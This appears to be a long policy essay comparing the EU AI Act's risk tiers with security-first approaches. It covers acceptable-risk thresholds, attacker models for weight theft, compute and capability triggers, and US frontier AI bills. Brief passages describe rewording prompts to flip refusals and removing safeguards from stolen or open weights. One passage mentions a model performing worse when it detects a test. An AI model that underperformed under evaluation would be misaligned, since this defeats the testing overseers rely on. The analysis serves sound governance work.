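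The law professor Martin Ebers accepts the general case for risk-based regulation but thinks the Act departs from it. His paper *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) acknowledges support from CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, and states that the views are his own. This support is relevant because several of his proposals would reduce companies' duties, though he also criticises the Act for regulating too little in places.

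Ebers objects that the Act sorts systems into closed categories based on typical cases and does not assess each system, so Annex III can cover tools that do little harm, such as software that finds duplicate records or improves the wording of a text. Their providers can claim the exemption but must justify it themselves. A workout app or a robot that chats with elderly people in care could affect its users' bodies or mental health, yet it may avoid the high-risk tier because it isn't a medical device.

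He also points out that the Act doesn't apply to killer robots or most self-driving vehicles. These examples are weaker because national security is outside the EU's powers, and vehicles have their own safety laws, which are due to incorporate similar requirements.

The main defence of the list is legal certainty. A start-up and its investors can check whether exam scoring is on the list before the start-up writes any code. If the law judged each system individually, providers would begin by estimating the danger of their own products, and they would have an interest in estimating low. The exemption already creates this problem on a smaller scale and makes the list less certain, especially while the guidelines are late.

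The Commission can also amend Annex III without a new statute, but only within the eight areas the annex already covers. It may add a use if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed, and remove one that no longer poses significant risks. Fitness isn't one of the eight areas, so the workout app would probably stay out. Adding an area or a ban requires legislation, and the ban on sexual images came two years after the Act entered into force.

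That same legislation could have addressed Ebers's objections about excessive regulation. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks it missed the opportunity and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". This is too harsh on the product route, where the Omnibus narrowed what counts as a safety component and moved machinery to its own safety law. It is fairer for Annex III systems such as the exam scorer, whose main duties are almost unchanged but start sixteen months later.

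When the Commission proposed the Act, it acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Ebers criticises it for conducting no practical studies of its own and relying heavily on a public consultation, which used closed questions and suggested answers. The member states and the Parliament then added categories with little or no explanation. He concludes that the tiers are a political compromise and "largely arbitrary".

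Calling the list "arbitrary" goes too far. The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Lawmakers could see without statistics that a wrongly failed exam or a wrongly refused loan is serious, but they had little data to estimate how often such mistakes would happen. The list therefore ranks uses better by the severity of a mistake than by its likelihood. This weakens the third premise but doesn't refute it, especially since providers will have to collect evidence once their systems are in use, and the Commission must consider reported harm when it amends the list.

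Ebers argues that people take risks for the sake of benefits, so a law that considers only the risks can't find the right balance. His example is a medical system that predicts more accurately than a transparent one, though nobody can follow its reasoning. EU medical device law allows a manufacturer to argue that the benefit outweighs the risk, but he finds it unclear whether the AI Act does.

The criticism is only partly right. When the Commission decides whether to add a use to Annex III, it must consider the size and likelihood of the benefits to individuals and society. But this requirement applies only to the list. The risk management provisions for systems already classified as high-risk don't mention benefits, so the maker of the medical system still lacks a clear answer.

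Ebers himself also gives a good reason to limit such weighing. He argues that fundamental rights do not come in degrees, and that society-wide calculations can dismiss even immense harm to an individual. If an AI exam scorer discriminates against a pupil, the hours it saves teachers don't help that pupil. Weighing benefits is more convincing when the same person bears the risk and gets the benefit, as a patient often does.

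Ebers argues that a truly risk-based law regulates applications, not the technology behind them. The duties for models with systemic risk break this rule because they apply regardless of how a model is used. He also considers systemic risk too vague to measure, because the concept covers effects on the market or society as a whole and gives providers no guidance on which risks to look for.

The two schemes follow different logics, but lawmakers added the second because some risks do not appear in any declared use. A provider may sell a model as a coding assistant, but a criminal can use the same skills that help programmers repair software to break into it, and no provider will declare that as the intended purpose. The high-risk rules cover foreseeable misuse only for systems already classified as high-risk, which ordinary coding assistants are not.

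The second premise therefore works well for exam scorers but badly for very capable models, whose dangerous abilities are available in every product that gives users full access to the model. The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer because, although the code of practice gives some guidance, developers cannot determine from the Act's definition or the word "adequate" when they have done enough.

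### How much risk is acceptable

The rules for high-risk systems have a similar problem. The Act requires the provider to reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable", but sets no figure. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) reviewed rules in the EU, China and the United States and found that no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or provides a technical way to verify it. In aviation, by contrast, a critical function such as flight control must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per hour.

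The AI Act requires providers to test against probabilistic thresholds, but lets them choose the thresholds. Two companies could choose very different ones for the same kind of exam-scoring system. California's SB 53 gives figures for the severity of a catastrophe, in deaths and dollars, but describes the probability only as "foreseeable and material".

Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which it applies, which is a value judgement. A statistical test would then check whether the system stays below that limit. The test makes many small random changes to an input and records how confident the system is in its best wrong answer after each one. It fits a bell curve to these scores and uses the curve to estimate how often a random change would cause an error. It doesn't need access to the system's internals.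 On small networks of about 300 neurons, where an exact count is possible, its estimates were within 1% of the true figure.

A simpler calculation shows how demanding a numerical limit can be. Suppose the authority allows an exam scorer to make a serious error in at most one script in a thousand. If the true error rate were exactly that high, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* randomly chosen scripts would be

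(1 − 0.001)^*n*.

This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3,000. A company that tests 3,000 scripts without a serious error can therefore be 95% confident that it meets the limit, and that much testing is manageable. For the aviation limit, the same method would take about three billion hours of faultless operation, or more than 340,000 years. Aircraft makers meet the limit because they can trace and check how conventional software works, and nobody can yet do this for a large neural network.

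The authority would also have to decide whose errors to count, because a single limit for the whole population would not be enough. If dyslexic pupils wrote 2% of the scripts and all the serious errors affected them, a system that just met the limit would misjudge one in twenty of their scripts. Ebers describes this danger of relying on averages.

Test results can mislead in other ways. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the form of a prompt made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20%. They take this as proof that benchmarks can certify unsafe systems. This result is a good reason to distrust a test that uses only one wording, although an evaluator could test many. Levy and Perl acknowledge that their own method is also limited, because the bell curve doesn't fit every kind of system and input.

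More importantly for frontier models, their method is designed for random failures and deliberately leaves out attackers. Suppose a model refuses 999 out of 1,000 requests for help with a weapon. An ordinary user who asks once has a 0.1% chance of getting an answer, but someone who tries a thousand different wordings, each with the same odds, will get at least one answer 63% of the time. RAND's security levels suit this problem better because they start from the attacker and the attacker's effort. But RAND defines the levels in words such as "likely", so they don't supply the missing number either.

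## How each design understands risk and harm

A risk-tier design assumes officials can estimate risk in advance by combining the probability of a harm with its severity. A security-first design assumes an attacker will look for the weakest point, so the probability of harm depends on the defence itself. The designs also cover different harms. US frontier laws cover mass casualties or enormous damage, while the EU adds manipulation, violations of rights and threats to infrastructure.

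### Accidents and attacks

*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) compares the Act's tiers with the safety-regulation principle ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Under ALARP, some risks are intolerable and some are small enough to accept. A company may run the risks in between once the cost of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Act's bans, lowest tier and high-risk duties match these three bands fairly well, respectively.

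This way of thinking suits accidents. An AI exam scorer's errors are not deliberately aimed at the pupils whose scripts it is most likely to misjudge, and if the provider halves the error rate in one school, errors do not increase in another as a result.

Analysts have applied similar arithmetic to deliberate attacks. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defend the use of probabilities for terrorism and give a formula that is common in US homeland security:

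risk = probability of an attack × probability that it succeeds × loss if it does.

Analysts call the three factors threat, vulnerability and consequence. The formula can give a bad answer when the attacker has a choice.

### A thief with two targets

Suppose a law requires strong protection for models above a certain threshold, and model A is just above it while model B is just below. Model A is worth 100 to a thief, who has a 2% chance of stealing it. Model B is worth 80, and the thief has a 30% chance of stealing it. For simplicity, assume that the thief makes one attempt and that the public loses as much as the thief gains.

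The expected loss from an attempt is 0.02 × 100 = 2 for model A and 0.3 × 80 = 24 for model B. If an attempt is equally likely to target either model, the expected loss is the average, 13. If the thief chooses the model with the higher expected loss, it is 24.

A regulator who relied on the average might tighten the rules for model A because it is more valuable. Cutting the thief's chance of success there from 2% to 1% would lower the average to 12.5. But the thief would still target model B, and the loss would still be 24.

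Now suppose the law limits the thief to a 10% chance of stealing either model. Model A has become five times easier to steal, but the thief's expected gain is at most 10.

Identical protection isn't quite the ideal. If *a* and *b* are the thief's chances with the two models, the thief has no preference when

100*a* = 80*b*.

Model B can therefore be up to 1.25 times as easy to steal as model A before it becomes the better target, but the original law made it 15 times as easy. A much less valuable model could go without protection. Even if a thief always succeeded in stealing a model worth 5, they would gain less on average than by targeting either of the other two. A thief with time for several attempts might take it as well, though. Tiers can protect against theft if protection rises roughly in line with a model's value and doesn't drop sharply at a threshold.

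### What the attacker knows

The average of 13 is wrong for this thief because it puts the threat to each model at one half, however weak the protection, when model B attracts the thief because it is vulnerable. Louis Anthony Cox's objections to the formula, in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008), include that it ignores such correlations between threat and vulnerability, and that its scores don't show how best to divide a defence budget. He recommends modelling a defender who works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses a defence accordingly.

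Attackers may also learn things that the defender doesn't know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine two attacks, for instance on two ports, either of which could kill a million people. One has a 60% chance of success and the other 30%. The defender can afford to cut the deaths to 100,000 at one port or to 200,000 at both. On these odds the attacker should choose the attack that is more likely to succeed, so the defender should apparently spend everything on that port.

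But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether the likelier attack would work, they will turn to the other port in the 40% of cases where it wouldn't. Guarding only the likelier target then saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives. Splitting the budget saves (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 800,000 = 576,000, because it hedges against what the attacker might discover.

Records of past attacks can be misleading too. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, adapted here to model theft, thieves who bribed staff succeeded 46% of the time, and thieves who used stolen passwords 11% of the time. Bribery looks more dangerous only because elite groups made most of the bribery attempts, while less skilled groups made nearly all the password attempts. The elite groups succeeded 50% of the time with bribery and 91% with passwords, and the less skilled groups 5% and 10%. If the company concentrates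 on preventing bribery, it pushes both groups towards passwords, which work about twice as well for them. More incident reports would not correct this mistake unless they showed who the attackers were.

Ezell and colleagues, writing before this criticism, accepted that attackers adapt. They proposed that analysts estimate probabilities for the present defences and re-estimate them when those defences change. That is sensible for an agency that regularly updates its assessments, but less so for a legislature that sets a threshold and revisits it years later.

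They also point out that avoiding numbers has its own dangers. In 1951 US intelligence called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When one of the officials responsible later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. RAND's use of "likely" could cause the same confusion.

Brown and Cox (2011) insist in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, their reply to Ezell, that analysts cannot account for what terrorists know when the terrorists know more than the analysts do. This is a good reason not to guess which target an attacker will choose, but a weaker reason to avoid numbers altogether. In the two-model example, the regulator can limit the thief's chance of success to 10% without predicting whether the thief will prefer model A or B.

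### Attackers have budgets too

The thief in the example knows what each model is worth and how well its developer guards it, which is more than most real thieves know. A thief who knew only the values would try model A, and the expected loss would be 2, well below the average. If an attempt cost the thief 15, a 10% chance of success would make both models unprofitable, and a thief interested only in profit would give up.

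There is good evidence that many attackers economise on effort. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) argue that writing a new attack is expensive, so criminals who attack large numbers of computers keep using an old one while it is still profitable. Records of two million attack signatures from the security company Symantec fit this account. Attackers usually exploited only one flaw in each version of a program, preferred easy flaws, and in about a fifth of cases were still using the same methods 1,000 days later. Earlier research cited in the paper found that web attackers used about 100 of 50,000 known flaws.

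A company facing mass attackers can reasonably start by fixing the flaws they exploit most often. But Allodi and colleagues distinguish mass attackers from specialised groups that pick a few valuable targets, study them, and tailor the attack to them. The people most likely to steal a frontier model belong to these specialised groups. An article published by USENIX (2018), a computing association, casts doubt on whether probabilities are a meaningful way to calculate the risk from targeted attacks.

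The data also date from around 2016, when finding and exploiting a new flaw took a lot of skilled work. If models like Mythos make this much easier, ordinary criminals will have less reason to reuse old attacks.

But overestimating the opponent is expensive. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* examines the more than $1 trillion that the United States added to domestic security spending in the decade after the September 2001 attacks. It argues that officials concentrated on worst cases, neglected probability and exaggerated what terrorists could do. The extra spending would have been justified only if it had stopped 1,667 otherwise successful attacks a year, or more than four a day.

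It is safer to assume that anyone trying to steal frontier model weights is well informed. A leading intelligence service has the money to investigate several developers before choosing a target, and a developer can't take back a stolen copy. The same assumption would be wasteful for most hiring tools, whose most likely attackers are applicants trying to improve their own scores.

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) combines both approaches. Developers that sign it must write scenarios for how each systemic risk could lead to harm, estimate the risk, and normally define risk tiers with safety and security measures for each. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. These forecasts are especially useful for security because the strongest protections take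 years to build. Where the code's list of risks is unclear, developers interpret it partly by considering probability and severity together, as the Act usually does.

### Which harms count

According to CSIS's comparison, all current US frontier AI bills define a catastrophe as causing at least a high minimum of casualties or financial damage. They also limit which causes count. All cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that an AI commits with little human control. Most also cover loss of control over the AI.

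The AI Act's definition of systemic risk has no such minimum and also covers harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

| Harm | Current US frontier laws and bills | EU rules for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | More than 50 to 100, depending on the bill | No set number |
| Economic damage | More than $1 billion | No set sum |
| Disruption of infrastructure | Only if it causes a toll or damage on that scale | Included |
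| Large-scale manipulation | Only if it causes a toll or damage on that scale | Included |
| Violations of fundamental rights | Not in themselves | Included |

The difference is smaller in practice than the table suggests. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a guide to the code of practice by the Dutch organisation ALLAI, lists four systemic risks that require particular attention. Three of them also appear in most of the US bills: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and offensive hacking. The fourth is harmful manipulation. For other risks, such as harm to democratic processes, the developer first analyses whether its model poses them.

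In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) criticises the EU for leaving so much to developers. Like Ebers, he doubts that anyone can measure systemic risk, which he regards as a stand-in for uncertainty about what these models will do. A court can count deaths or add up repair bills, but it would struggle to decide how much a particular model had damaged democracy.

### Unfair hiring and early theft

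The drawback of a clear minimum is that serious harm can fall outside the law. Suppose a hiring tool screens two million applications a year and unfairly rejects 1% of them, and each of those applicants loses $60,000 in pay. The losses would total $1.2 billion, but they would almost certainly not count as a catastrophe under SB 53, because the applicants lost wages, not property, and the losses came from 20,000 separate decisions rather than a single incident. A law that only protected the model's weights would help these applicants even less.

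Under the AI Act, one such rejection could count as a "serious incident". The European Commission's list of definitions applies this term to breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, as well as to a single death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

American lawmakers can reply that frontier laws were never meant to regulate hiring and that employers already have to obey discrimination law. This division is fair, but it works only if the other laws can deal with AI. For example, a job applicant who doesn't know why an AI tool rejected them will find it hard to bring a discrimination case.

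Including rights makes risk harder to calculate, since harms such as bias or loss of privacy are difficult to quantify. Teichmann expects standards bodies and regulators to develop ways to measure these harms over time. This seems achievable for hiring, where an auditor can compare rejection rates for equally qualified groups, although people still have to decide what difference is tolerable. Carey's complaint about measurement is more convincing for society-wide harms from general-purpose models, where there may be no comparable group.

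Use-based tiers can miss the theft of a model's weights. If a thief copies the weights before anyone has built a product with the model, there is no intended purpose to classify. The theft may not be a serious incident under the general definition either, since it need not immediately injure anyone, disrupt infrastructure or damage property. By the time the thief's use of the model hurts someone, it is too late to protect the weights.

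The Act's rules for models with systemic risk fill part of this gap. Under the code of practice, developers manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They must have their safety and security framework in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release.

Carey sees another gap between the rules for models and the rules for systems. A company might build a research assistant for biologists on a frontier model. The model's developer would have to assess whether the model could help someone make a weapon, but the company that built the assistant might have few duties, because its product isn't on the high-risk list.

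He also points out that the Act sorts systems into four tiers but models into only two, those that pose systemic risk and those that don't. Unless the Commission designated Model B individually, none of the Act's special duties for models with systemic risk, including the cybersecurity duty, would apply to it, and a thief could take advantage of their absence.

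## What brings a duty into force

Model B in the theft example was an easy target because it sat just below a legal threshold. Every frontier AI law needs a threshold. Lawmakers can base it on a system's purpose, the computing power used to train the model, the model's capabilities in tests, or the developer's size. Their choice determines who has duties and how early those duties begin, which matters especially when the danger is theft.

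### Declared use

The assumption behind a use-based trigger is that the danger comes from the job an AI system does and that the provider knows the job in advance. This is true of the exam scorer. But as Ebers complained, the EU's list also covers some nearly harmless tools, and it leaves out the coding assistant that a criminal uses for hacking.

Use-based duties also start too late to prevent theft, because a model has no intended purpose until someone builds a product with it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think any dangerous properties will probably develop during training, before any use-based rule applies.

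They still see a role for use-based rules. Their proposal does not cover narrow software, such as programs that process insurance claims or recognise faces. Declared use is a sensible trigger for duties on such programs, because a program that processes insurance claims can do little else.

### Training compute

A compute trigger assumes that more training makes a model more capable, and that more capable models are more dangerous. Developers can estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

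training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the individual numbers in the weights, and tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. Predicting the next token takes about two operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more for each.

For a model with 150 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, this gives

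6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities and so poses systemic risk. This model is just under that threshold. If it were trained on 12 trillion tokens, it would use 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, and its provider would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and secure it. The extra text might improve the model slightly, but hardly enough to justify such a large change in duties.

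Neither version comes close to the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53. A model of this size would need about 111 trillion tokens to reach it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) puts the training text of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. A model trained on that much text would reach the threshold at about 1.1 trillion parameters. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only those parameters.

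Neither figure is based on a measurement of danger. The EU's threshold is low enough to include GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10^26 as a stopgap until the Commerce Secretary could define something better, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. California's failed SB 1047 used the same number to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had found models above this threshold especially likely to cause a catastrophe.

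Compute still has advantages as a trigger. Caputo explains that large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, which officials can track, and that developers can roughly predict a model's performance from the compute and data used to train it. A compute threshold also places the burden on large companies rather than users. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, so the law can impose duties before there is anything to steal.

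### Computation after initial training

The rule of thumb covers pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model with further training, for example by rewarding it for solving problems correctly. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that pretraining once took about 99% of a model's training compute, but that by mid-2025 industry observers estimated that the later stages took 10 to 20%.

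This could decide whether the model with 10 trillion tokens is covered. If its later training makes up 10% of the total, the total is

9 × 10^24 / 0.9 = 10^25 FLOP,

which is exactly on the EU's line. At 20% it is 1.125 × 10^25, which is over.

The total also depends on what the law counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computing used to produce artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer had to restart from an earlier point. A model that keeps learning while customers use it might never have a final total. If a model above the line discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a successor below the line, it is unclear whether the law should cover the successor.

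Lawmakers can answer these questions, but their answers may vary from state to state. A model could then count as a frontier model in one state but not in another, and developers would have a reason to choose accounting methods that keep them below the threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

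Even a careful count of training compute leaves out inference compute, the computing a model uses to answer a request. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 3 × 10^11 for the model in the example, so a 500-token answer takes 1.5 × 10^14. If the model first works through 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 200 times as much computing and will often give a better answer. Its training compute stays the same because its weights haven't changed.

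A reasoning model's abilities therefore depend partly on how much its user spends, which a training threshold doesn't measure. Smaller models have also caught up quickly. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was probably trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Caputo doubts that the AI Act's phrase about the "cumulative" compute used for training can include reasoning unless it is read quite broadly.

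Caputo wrote when companies were reportedly disappointed with the returns from larger pretraining runs, and he acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether scaling up pretraining was reaching its limit. His criticism of thresholds doesn't depend on which experts were right, because it requires only that other methods also add dangerous abilities.

Compute thresholds can also cover too many models. As chips become cheaper, more companies will exceed any fixed threshold with models that are no longer near the frontier. SB 1047's sponsors responded by limiting the bill to models whose training compute also cost at least $100 million. Training compute is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models officials should examine first, but a poor measure of how much protection each one needs.

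### Tested capability

A rule could instead depend directly on what a model can do. Companies already use this approach in their voluntary policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of 12 developers. These policies set thresholds at which a capability would pose severe risk and require new protections, including stronger security for the model's weights. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, starts by identifying such capability levels.

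A trigger based on capability tests tracks the danger most closely, but it assumes that testers can find an ability before an attacker does. They may miss it if they give the model too little time to reason or fail to connect it to the right tools. A model that performs worse when it detects a test would also escape the duty. On the other hand, a poorly designed biology test could classify a model as dangerous for repeating textbook facts.

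Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to help the public and the government find out how dangerous these models are. If a developer owes duties only after someone has shown that its model is dangerous, the law does little to produce that evidence. They also point out that abilities are hardest to measure during training, when a developer most needs to know about them.

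The AI Act uses both capability and compute to identify models that pose systemic risk. Formally, a model qualifies if evaluations show high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it has them. Compute above a threshold creates only a presumption that the model has such capabilities. But the EU's AI Office can't test every general-purpose model, and Caputo expects the threshold to matter more than "presumption" suggests because it gives officials a definite cutoff.

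Legislators could make this division explicit. Developers whose models exceed a low compute threshold would have to test them, and the results would determine which safeguards the developers must adopt. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would then have to run the tests but would not need a secure data centre. A small but dangerous model could still fall below the threshold and go untested.

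### Regulating the company

In their paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating AI developers as companies. A law might cover any developer whose yearly spending on AI research or on computing exceeds a set amount. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their risky products change quickly.

A company-based law would avoid many disputes about individual models. Officials would not need to decide whether o1-mini is covered, because the law would apply to OpenAI regardless of which models it built. Duties would apply throughout training and internal use. They could also cover risks that don't come from a model itself, such as an employee sabotaging the systems that keep the company's models safe. And they would cover complete AI systems, whose abilities increasingly come from the software around a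 model as well as the model.

Caputo's account of the EU offers some indirect support. He thinks European regulators have probably relied on having only a few leading companies to watch. Whenever OpenAI makes a new model, the Commission can decide that the Act covers it. If he is right, the EU already uses the developer's identity as an informal trigger.

A spending threshold can miss a small company that builds something dangerous. The company might download a strong open-weight model, remove its safeguards and train it further on hacking, for far less than any likely threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is about new kinds of risk, which they expect to come from the few companies that can afford to build the most advanced systems. Watching those companies can give society warning of such risks, but it won't stop a small company from misusing the same capabilities once they become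 cheap.

This objection will become stronger if frontier development gets cheaper. Caputo expects many more companies to produce frontier models if pretraining stops being the main source of progress. Regulators would then have to lower a spending threshold, which would make it cover many companies that pose no special danger.

A spending threshold can also include the wrong large companies, such as a carmaker that spends billions on AI for driving but doesn't train a general-purpose model. Lawmakers could count only spending on general-purpose models, but they would then have to define those models, and some of the old disputes would return.

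Companies could also dispute the accounting, for instance how to count an engineer who works only partly on AI. Such disputes are a smaller problem for a spending threshold than for a compute threshold. Only a handful of companies build frontier systems, and each system is very expensive, so lawmakers can probably choose a spending figure that few companies are close to. A compute figure that few models are close to is much harder to find, because the same company may release models of several sizes.

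The company-based approach is therefore better for early duties, such as securing research and reporting what happens inside a laboratory, but it helps less in deciding how strongly to protect a particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that it should replace every other rule, and they leave open what the company's duties should be.

### Where American laws and bills draw the line

Most American frontier laws combine triggers. Under SB 53, compute determines who is a frontier developer, and revenue then determines who owes the fuller duties. New York's RAISE Act also applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 follows the same pattern. Its audit requirement applies to large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

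| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Training compute above 10^26, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Large frontier developer |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Not enacted | Training compute above 10^26, then two steps based on revenue and AI spending |
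| FRONTIER Act, revised | Not enacted | Advanced model, which outside organisations evaluate |
| MONITOR Act | Not enacted | Release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Internal or external deployment of a frontier model |

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. His Democratic partner on the bill was Lori Trahan. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes three groups of developers, each with all the duties of the group below it:

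- a frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations;
- a large frontier developer also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending;
- a very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending.

The bill measures the money over the preceding 36 months and includes affiliated companies, so a developer can't escape by splitting into subsidiaries. The first group must publish a report when it deploys a new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents, such as the theft of weights. Only the two larger groups must write and follow a safety framework, which includes cybersecurity for the weights. The largest developers would also need continuous outside assessment.

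The revenue condition leaves a gap. A laboratory could spend $3 billion on frontier models over three years but earn only $40 million because it keeps its best model for its own research. It would not count as large, so the bill would not require it to have a framework for protecting its weights, even though it might be an attractive target for thieves. It would also not have to write a public report for a model it never deployed. A test based on spending alone, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would include this laboratory.

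The July text would also let a new Commerce Department official raise the compute and money thresholds, but not lower them. The official could therefore respond if cheaper computing brought too many companies under the law, but not if better methods let developers produce dangerous abilities with less compute than the threshold. Suppose an ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations today and developers halve that amount every year. In two years it would take only 5 × 10^25, and the official could not lower the threshold to cover it. EU law is more flexible here because the Commission can designate a model that is below its compute threshold.

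The bill has one trigger based directly on danger. If the Commerce Secretary finds that a frontier model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can restrict its development, release or internal use. This power covers frontier developers of any size, so it could apply to the laboratory in the example, but only after officials learned of the danger.

The July text would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier AI, but still let them regulate how people use it. The revised bill, which Obernolte has not formally joined, doesn't override stronger state laws. It also has no binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which compares the three main proposals in Congress.

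The other two proposals differ most clearly over when a duty begins. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement alone wouldn't protect a model that a developer keeps for itself. The SAFE AI Act draft, by Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal deployment as well. It would also allow CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or how many resources the company uses to develop them.

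Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If model performance doubles every four months, as Rosen and Covino estimate, it would grow about 23-fold in that time. Any threshold Congress wrote into the bill now could be badly out of date before it applied.

### Hazard levels

On 17 November 2026, US Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, unveiled *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which proposes a way to connect security duties directly to risk tiers. Targeted News Service carried the announcement. The framework is a policy plan and not yet a bill.

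Kelly wants federal agencies to define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards that each level requires. The agencies would include the national standards institute NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. They would have six months to publish levels that cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would test them against real incidents. Federal examiners inside the companies would check that each model's safeguards match its risk and protect it from theft and misuse.

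The plan borrows from the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and from biosafety levels. The hazard categories depend mainly on how much radioactive material a facility holds and how far harm from an accident could spread. Biosafety levels run from 1, for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, to 4, for deadly ones that often have no vaccine or treatment, and each level adds working practices, equipment and building features. US rules for chemical plants later combined risk tiers with security in a similar way.

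An AI version might put a model that greatly helps amateurs make a biological weapon at level 3, and require SL4 security and strict checks on customers. The developer would then know which attackers it had to stop, which the AI Act's word "adequate" doesn't specify. The tier would determine how strong the security had to be, so risk tiers and security would no longer be rival starting points.

Companies now write their own capability thresholds, and Kelly's plan would give that job to the government. This would remove a conflict of interest, since a company saves money by placing its model at a lower level. The tests would still be uncertain, and some of the evidence about weapons would probably be classified.

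The plan's examiners would deal only with national security, and its levels don't cover discrimination, so someone whom a hiring tool unfairly rejects would still need a use-based law. The plan does include one use-based rule, which would require AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions to meet standards like those for weapons. The AI Act, by contrast, excludes systems used only for military purposes.

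Other disagreements would return when the agencies tried to define the levels. They can weigh radioactive material, but nobody has a comparable measure of a model's ability to help an attacker. Test results depend on the test used, the tools available, and how long the model may reason. The agencies could assume generous conditions and overprotect some models, or assume ordinary conditions and underrate what a determined attacker could achieve.

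The agencies would also have to decide whether to test a model with or without its safeguards. A model that reliably refuses to discuss nerve agents is less dangerous to sell than one that explains them. But someone who steals the weights can remove the refusals, so the level used for weight security should reflect what the model could do without them. The agencies may need two ratings, one for the stored weights and another for the service that customers use.

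Models can also be dangerous in one field and harmless in another. If a model is at level 4 for hacking but level 1 for biology, its weights need level 4 protection, because a thief would get all of its capabilities. Its developer could still let biologists use it freely while restricting requests about computer security. A single overall level would impose unnecessary checks on the biologists.

A harder dispute is whether abilities that are already widely available should count toward a model's level. The FRONTIER Act's July definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's help with weapons only if that help isn't "otherwise publicly available". On this approach, a closed model's level might fall once an open-weight model could do the same things. If levels measured ability alone, the closed model would still need expensive protection even though anyone could download an equivalent.

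Open-weight developers would have the most at stake. Published weights cannot be kept secret, so any level that requires weight security would forbid open release. A debate over whether to ban certain open-weight models would therefore become a debate over where to draw the line between levels 2 and 3.

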